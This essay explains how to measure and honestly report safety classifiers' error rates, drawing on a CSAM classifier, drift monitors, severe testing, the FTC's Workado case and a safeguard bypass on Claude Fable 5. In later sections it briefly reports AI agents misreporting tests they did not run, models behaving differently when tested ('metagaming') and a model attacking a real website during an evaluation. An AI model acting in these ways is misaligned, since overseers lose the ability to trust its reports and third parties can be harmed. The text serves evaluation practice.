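Some companies can't measure their FNR because they can't legally hold the harmful inputs. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for new CSAM images, which lists of known images can't catch, and made it free for organisations it approves. The classifier's model card (OpenAI, 2026) describes how it works and how well it performs, with separate sections on offline evaluation, online evaluation and testing by partners.

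The offline evaluation used images that were already labelled. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of such material, gave OpenAI access to data from past cases for training and evaluation. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier flagged 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Its FNR was therefore 38.7% for the first group and between 9.7% and 15.5% for the others. A platform's overall FNR will depend on the racial mix of the children in the abusive images people upload to it.

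Precision in an offline test is a poor guide to precision in use because it depends on the share of images that are abusive, which the testers choose. ROOST, which makes free safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the launch, reports in its post *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card explains why the two can differ.

The online evaluation used production images. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the flagged images as new abuse material. This is a precision figure, so it doesn't measure how many abusive images the classifier missed.

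The most widely repeated figure is OpenAI's estimate, reported by El Observador, that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than an existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Press accounts disagree about where the figure comes from. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* attributes it to early internal evaluations, and The Indian Express (2026) to early testing with partners. A company that wants to use the figure would need to know which account is right, because the images tested could be very different.

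UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, which cites The Hill, reports instead that the tool "falsely flags about 48% fewer images". That is a different claim. If the number of abusive images found stays the same, all of the flags that disappear were false, so false flags must fall by more than 48%. For example, suppose the old tool flags 1,000 images, of which 374 are abusive. The new classifier would flag 520, including the same 374, which gives the reported precision of 72%. False flags would fall from 626 to 146, or by 77%. (The 72% may come from a different test, so this is only an illustration.)

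The other published claim supports the first version. OpenAI says images flagged by the new classifier are about twice as likely to be abusive. Finding the same number of abusive images among 48% fewer flags would multiply precision by 1/0.52, or 1.9. If only the false flags fell by 48%, precision in the example would rise from 37% to 53%, well short of double.

A new user still has to choose a threshold and measure its effect on their own uploads. OpenAI requires approved organisations to have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, so they can use those reviews to measure precision. They can also test harmless images that are likely to cause false flags, such as family beach photos, and check whether resizing or compressing an image changes its score. Video needs particular care because, according to ROOST, OpenAI's card lists it as untested. The card also reports weaker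 performance on images of the youngest children.

Only someone with legal access to the material can measure the false negative rate (FNR). ROOST reports that OpenAI's card calls for shared, independent tests of these systems, and ROOST has started its own research into their accuracy. Until such tests include the kind of images a platform handles, the platform can only infer its FNR.

### When to test again

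A company should repeat the labelled test whenever it changes the prompt, model version, provider, preprocessing, threshold, decision rule or limit on replies. It can reuse the stored scores if only the threshold changes, and it needs only new labels if the labelling policy changes.

Unannounced changes are harder to catch. One approach is to monitor the scores on live traffic, which requires no labels. Leong's monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For each score, the share of recent inputs at or below it is compared with the share in the reference, and the statistic is the largest difference. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.3.

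Leong tested the monitor under 800 conditions, combining four classifiers, five kinds of change in the inputs, two window sizes and 20 random starting points. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100, the alarm came about 40 inputs after the change on average. False alarm rates on unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. A different statistical test that needs no tuning for each classifier had false alarm rates of 1% or less.

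These results have two limits. First, the changes were drastic, from harmless reference prompts to mostly harmful new ones. As Leong says, the study measures whether the monitor detects a change in the scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. A wave of attacks could trigger an alarm even if the classifier caught every attack. Second, false alarms became 5.4 times as common on mixed production traffic unless the monitor was recalibrated on similar traffic.

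A monitor of this kind can also miss small changes that matter. Two samples of 100 scores from the same traffic differ by more than about 0.19 on the KS statistic 5% of the time. If a route's FPR rises from 1% to 3% and the other scores stay the same, the KS gap is only about 0.02, which would take windows of roughly 9,000 scores to detect. Counting flags works much better, because 30 flags in 1,000 requests instead of the usual 10 would be very unlikely by chance.

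Neither method shows whether the classifier or the traffic has changed. To find out, the company can send a fixed set of inputs through each route every day and compare the scores with the original ones. The set should include many inputs close to the threshold. A few repeated runs at the start will show how much the scores normally vary.

| Scores on the fixed inputs | Scores or flag counts on live traffic | Likely explanation | Response |
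|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed or unchanged | New model, prompt or serving system | Repeat the labelled test on every route in the group |
| Unchanged | Changed | Different traffic | Label a new sample of the route's traffic |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No large change | Wait for the next scheduled test |

Other reasons to retest include a rise in empty or unusable replies, a fall in the share of flags that reviewers confirm, and a new group of customers. Scheduled tests are still necessary because attackers can find harmful inputs that the classifier scores as harmless, and a few of these will hardly change the daily figures.

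For now, it is better to respond to an alarm by labelling new inputs than by letting software adjust the old error rate automatically. Leong tested an automatic correction that reweighted old labelled data to resemble the new traffic. To calculate the weights, the software learned to tell old inputs from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, it could separate them perfectly, so it gave every old input the same minimum weight and corrected nothing, without any error message. Simplifying the data first helped with one kind of change, but Leong did not measure whether it helped with the other four.

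## Telling tested claims from claims that happened to be true

Suppose a company's website states, "We tested our filter on the mobile app, and its false positive rate there is under 1%." The company is claiming both that it ran the test and that the rate is under 1%. Either claim can be true without the other. The company could have tested carefully and still measured the wrong rate because of an unlucky sample, or it could have guessed the rate without testing and been right.

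In this case, the engineers had tested only the desktop app, where the filter flagged 6 of 3,000 benign messages, or 0.2% (95% interval 0.1% to 0.4%). In September, someone sent 3,000 benign messages through the mobile app, and the filter flagged 9, or 0.3%. The number on the website then looked right, but the company had not tested the mobile app in March.

What the company can honestly say about the mobile app depends on what it has done.

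| What the company did | What it can say |
|---|---|
| Sent labelled messages through the mobile app | The measured rate, with its sample and date |
| Tested the desktop app and has a reason to expect the same on mobile | The inferred rate, with the reason |
| Published a number without a test or a reason, and tested the app later | The measured rate from the later test, and that the earlier claim was untested |
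| Published a number without a test or a reason, and never tested the app | That it doesn't know the rate |

The website falls under the third row. Its only error was saying that the company had tested the mobile app when it hadn't yet, and a correction that reads "We have now tested the mobile app, and our figure stands" would leave that out. The company should withdraw that claim, explain that the number came from the desktop app, and publish the September result as a new one.

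This matters even though the number was right, because readers also use the word "tested" to decide how far to trust a company's other figures. Suppose the company had copied the desktop rate onto ten product pages. The September test would support the figure on one page and add no evidence for the other nine. A reader who believes the company tests every figure it publishes would trust those nine as well.

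The September result doesn't fully establish the March number either. If the company changed the filter's prompt in June, the mobile app's rate in March could have been 3%. Inferring the March rate from the September result requires records showing that nothing relevant changed in between.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that probably would have shown it to be false if it were. She calls this the severity requirement.

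An engineer who sends 20 benign messages through the mobile app and gets no flags has very little evidence that the false positive rate is under 1%. Even if the true rate were 5%, the engineer would get no flags 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With 300 messages and a true rate of 1%, the chance of getting no flags is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The table gives this chance for several combinations of message count and true rate.

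| Benign messages tested | True FPR 1% | True FPR 2% | True FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 60 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% | Under 0.001% |

The severity of a test depends on the claim as well as the sample, so sixty messages without a flag are a severe test of "the rate is under 5%" but a weak test of "the rate is under 1%".

Whether a test can check a claim also depends on where the messages were sent. The desktop test used 3,000 messages, but its result would have been the same whether the mobile app wrongly flagged 0.3% of benign messages or 30%. It could not have exposed a false claim about the mobile app, so by itself it doesn't test that claim. Testing the mobile app from a staff account that skips the filter would be just as useless, because no messages would be flagged however high the false positive rate was.

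In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) distinguishes well-tested claims from highly probable ones. Suppose the company knows from experience that 90% of its apps have a false positive rate of 0.5% and the rest have a rate of 5%. Before any test, the mobile app has a 90% chance of having the lower rate. After 20 messages without a flag, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 96%.

A customer might reasonably act on the 96%, and many Bayesian statisticians would say that nothing else matters. The company could truthfully call the claim probable. But nearly all of that confidence came from experience with other apps, so describing the claim as the result of a test on the mobile app would mislead readers, whichever school of statistics is right.

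### Holding the evidence before making the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treats an advertising claim made without evidence as a violation, even if the claim later turns out to be true. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which sold subscriptions to a detector of AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the complaint alleged that the accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado could not substantiate it at the time.

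Workado allegedly applied an accuracy figure to the wrong kind of text. The FTC alleged in its complaint that the model behind the detector was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while customers typically submitted marketing copy and other plain writing. Workado had never tested whether the accuracy held for such text. CyberScoop reports that the model came from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, and that its AI-written training text came only from ChatGPT. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

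The figure that the FTC set against the 98% also needs care, because sources describe it differently. In its press release, the FTC gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official said the detector did no better than a coin toss. But Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that quotes the complaint, reports that the model correctly identified AI-generated text 53.2% of the time, and the FTC's analysis also refers to AI-generated text.

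If that description is right, the detector caught 53.2% of AI-written text, so its false negative rate was about 47%. The figure doesn't show how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing. The coin-toss comparison is fair if it flagged about half of the human writing. If it flagged none, its accuracy on an even mix of human and AI text would be about 77%, still far below 98%.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about a detector's effectiveness, both when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. If a product's model keeps changing, an old test would probably not justify repeating its result.

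Workado must also keep records that would answer many of the questions about routes:

- the test protocol and the reasons for its methods and metrics
- the test data, with their sources and the share of each class
- how the processing of the test data differed from the processing of the training data
- why the test data suit the product's expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices

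Workado also has to keep any evidence that contradicts a claim, including customer complaints. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined. The FTC's analysis of the proposed order described a duty to publish a statement about the supporting evidence, but the final order contains no such provision, so customers may never see the evidence Workado has to keep.

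The order also requires Workado to send customers an email that is close to an ideal correction. In it, Workado tells them that the FTC found no proof for the 98% claim, and that the company has stopped making the claim and won't make others it can't prove. The email does not replace 98% with another number.

### Valid in principle and valid as applied

Courts that hear forensic evidence need to know whether a method works in general and whether someone used it properly in the case before them. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, draws this distinction for methods of comparing samples such as DNA, fingerprints and bitemarks. In the report, a method has foundational validity if studies show that it can give reliable results, and experience or professional practice can't replace those studies. Validity as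 applied concerns how people use the method in practice.

A benchmark result for a classifier is mostly evidence that the model can separate harmful from benign inputs under some conditions. A company that quotes the result for its mobile app also needs evidence that the app runs the classifier the same way the benchmark did.

PCAST called proficiency testing, which measures how often an examiner gets the right answer, "the only way" to establish validity as applied. The FBI (2016) objected to this standard of proof, which it thought contradicted a report by the National Academy of Sciences. It also called the PCAST report's assertions broad and unsupported. PCAST (2017) addressed comments from critics and others in an addendum.

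The FBI's objection is stronger for software than for human examiners. Two apps that send the same text to the same server can differ in fewer ways than two people looking at the same fingerprint, so configuration records and replayed inputs can replace part of a full test. But someone has to check the records first, because classifiers described as "the same" often share only a product name.

### Anthropic's statement about Fable 5's new classifier

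On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way to get past the model's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases" but flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

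Batalis, a biochemist who writes about AI evaluations, suggests asking of any result what the experiment measured and what claims that supports. She points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that a result can be valid and still not support a broader claim. In her example, a model finds errors that researchers have planted in published laboratory protocols, but it may or may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed.

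Anthropic's two statements leave much of this open.

| Detail | Stated | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that should trigger the classifier | The technique in Amazon's report | How many attempts, and how much their wording varied |
| Block rate | Over 99% of cases | The counts, an interval, and what a "case" is |
| Benign coding requests | The classifier flags more of them | The false positive rate before and after the change |
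| Route | Nothing specific to the test | Which apps or APIs Anthropic tested, with what settings |

The sample size matters for a number this close to 100%. If the classifier blocked 199 of 200 attempts, Anthropic could report 99.5%, but the true rate could be as low as about 97%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 99%, Anthropic would need at least 299 independent attempts, even if the classifier blocked every one.

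The unit matters because attackers can try again. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of getting through at least once. If "case" means a whole session with many attempts, the same percentage describes much stronger protection.

The 99% figure measures how well Anthropic closed the reported gap. It doesn't mean that the false negative rate is below 1%, even for the one technique. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. By this account, many of the requests that the new classifier blocks may not be harmful, and some of those it passes may do no damage. The figure also doesn't show how well the classifier catches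 dangerous requests in general, or what happens when someone uses a different technique.

Anthropic adds that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and it includes no error rates. Because it describes both versions as equally strong, it isn't evidence that the new one is better.

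For benign requests, "more often" could describe a rise from 1% to 1.1% or from 1% to 10%. In a later post, Anthropic gives a labelling rule. It lists debugging, secure coding and security education among the benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block, and says any blocks there are likely to be false positives. A category of low-risk uses, with both defensive and offensive value, falls between these and high-risk requests. Anthropic generally intends to allow these low-risk uses but blocks "a large fraction" of them to be safe. An evaluator who counts those blocks as errors will get a higher false positive rate than one who doesn't, and Anthropic publishes neither rate.

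The block rates that people measured in June are for the old configuration, and the tester who used academic questions had already called those rates a snapshot. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions is no longer an upper limit, because the new classifier flags more requests. In early July there was still a reason to rely on the June rates for the biology questions, since the announcement mentioned a change only to the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update to the other filters, so that reason no longer applies. The old rates might still be close to the current ones, but confirming that would require a new test.

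According to Ryan, Anthropic's November advice on safety evaluations also calls for reporting statistical uncertainty. The June announcement gives no interval for the 99% and doesn't describe the test configuration.

### Results carried over from other models

Developers often use results from one model in an argument about another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely in the models the report covers. Another is based on an assessment of the covered models themselves.

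Stating the argument from earlier models as a separate claim is good practice, because readers can accept or reject it separately from the rest. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and the argument from earlier models depends on this not happening.

By Mayo's standard, experience with earlier models can't test a claim about a new one, because that experience would be the same however the new model behaved. The test has to come from the assessment of the new models. Earlier experience can still make the claim more probable before testing, as experience with other apps did for the company with the mobile app.

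A dispute about Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how easily evidence about one model can be used to support a claim about another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps up to 3. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, uses this estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 doesn't trigger one of its risk thresholds. But he notes that the estimate refers to an internal system called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. METR had access to an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released model.

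He considers the models reasonably close, so the estimate is relevant, but it is not a measurement of Mythos 5.2. It also matters which model is stronger. If a stronger early version had stayed below a threshold, that would be a good argument that the weaker release does too. If the early version had crossed the threshold, the release might still be below it.

Some claims about a classifier follow very reliably from an earlier measurement and need no new test. For example, if a filter has a false positive rate of 0.8% at a threshold of 0.5, its rate at 0.9 on the same messages and scores is at most 0.8%, because raising a threshold never adds flags.

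### Checking that a reported test took place

A statement that someone ran a test can itself be false. Companies increasingly have AI agents run tests, and an agent that can't log in to one of six apps might still report that all six passed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes testing its GPT-6.2 models for a closely related failure, in which a model conceals or misrepresents an obstacle that stopped it from completing a task.

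The company can check an agent's report against records that the agent didn't write. If the agent reports 3,000 messages on each of six apps, each app's log should contain 3,000 matching message IDs. Asking the agent whether it ran the tests is a much weaker check, because an agent that misreported the first time could do so again.

People also run tests under conditions different from those they report, often without knowing it. The SC Media column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an evaluation in which the testers told an OpenAI model that it had no internet access, although it did. The model attacked a real website whose domain name happened to match a fictional target's. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in tests of Fable 5, even professional evaluators could not readily tell whether Fable or a weaker model was answering.

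The column argues that every evaluation should leave a receipt recording the version and configuration that ran. If an evaluator discovers a fault three months later, the receipt shows which results the fault affects. This summer, Anthropic was able to review more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Without such records, a company that learns of a fault has to treat every result from the period as doubtful.

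### When there are too many routes to test

A company with five apps, four prompts, three thresholds and ten languages has 600 configurations. Testing each with 300 benign inputs would take 180,000 labelled inputs, and harmful inputs would be even harder to collect. OpenAI similarly says that nobody can test whether a model behaves as intended in every situation it might encounter, so it relies on tests in more limited settings and treats how well the results generalise as a research question.

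OpenAI's findings show why each kind of claim needs to be checked separately. Some models often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself. OpenAI found that these models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the test rate did not carry over. However, models that scored better in the test tended to do better in production. On this evidence, the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often they respect warnings in production.

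Because a company can't test everything, it has good reason to infer some error rates, but not to describe them as measured. An inference is legitimate if the company labels it as an inference and checks the conditions it depends on. Checking those conditions can take much less work than a full test.

The company in the opening example could have checked its claim about the mobile app in March without labelling a single message. Suppose it had taken one request from each of 20,000 mobile users and found that the filter flagged 80, or 0.4%. It would not have known how many of the 80 were mistakes. But if at least 90% of the requests were benign, a false positive rate of 1% would have produced about 180 false flags or more, and a total of 80 would be almost impossible. The count is therefore a severe test of the claim that the false positive rate is under 1%, provided the log records every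 flag.

This count, like any count of flags, can't be used to estimate the false negative rate. A company that can afford only a few labelled tests should therefore use more of them to look for missed harm, where cheap checks rarely help.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Short claims are convenient, and they do little damage if readers can find out what they stand for. Anthropic explains in its November advice that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. The company in the example needs to do the same for "We tested our filter on the mobile app, and its false positive rate there is under 1%." In March it could have written this instead:

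> Between March 2 and 6, 2026, the company sent 3,000 benign messages through the desktop app, using model version 2026-02, prompt version 7 and a threshold of 0.8. The messages were a random sample of February's desktop traffic, one per session, and two reviewers had judged each one benign under policy version 5. The filter flagged 6 messages, a false positive rate of 0.2% (95% interval 0.1% to 0.4%). Replies without a usable verdict counted as flags. The company has not sent labelled messages through the mobile app, which uses the same model version, prompt and threshold. It infers that the false positive rate there is under 1%, because the filter flagged 80 of 20,000 mobile requests sampled that week, one per user. The rate could plausibly reach 1% only if about half of the 20,000 requests were harmful. The company has not measured the false negative rate on either app.

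If a product page has room for only one line, it could read, "False positive rate 0.2% on desktop (3,000 messages, March 2026); estimated under 1% on mobile, not yet tested with labelled messages."
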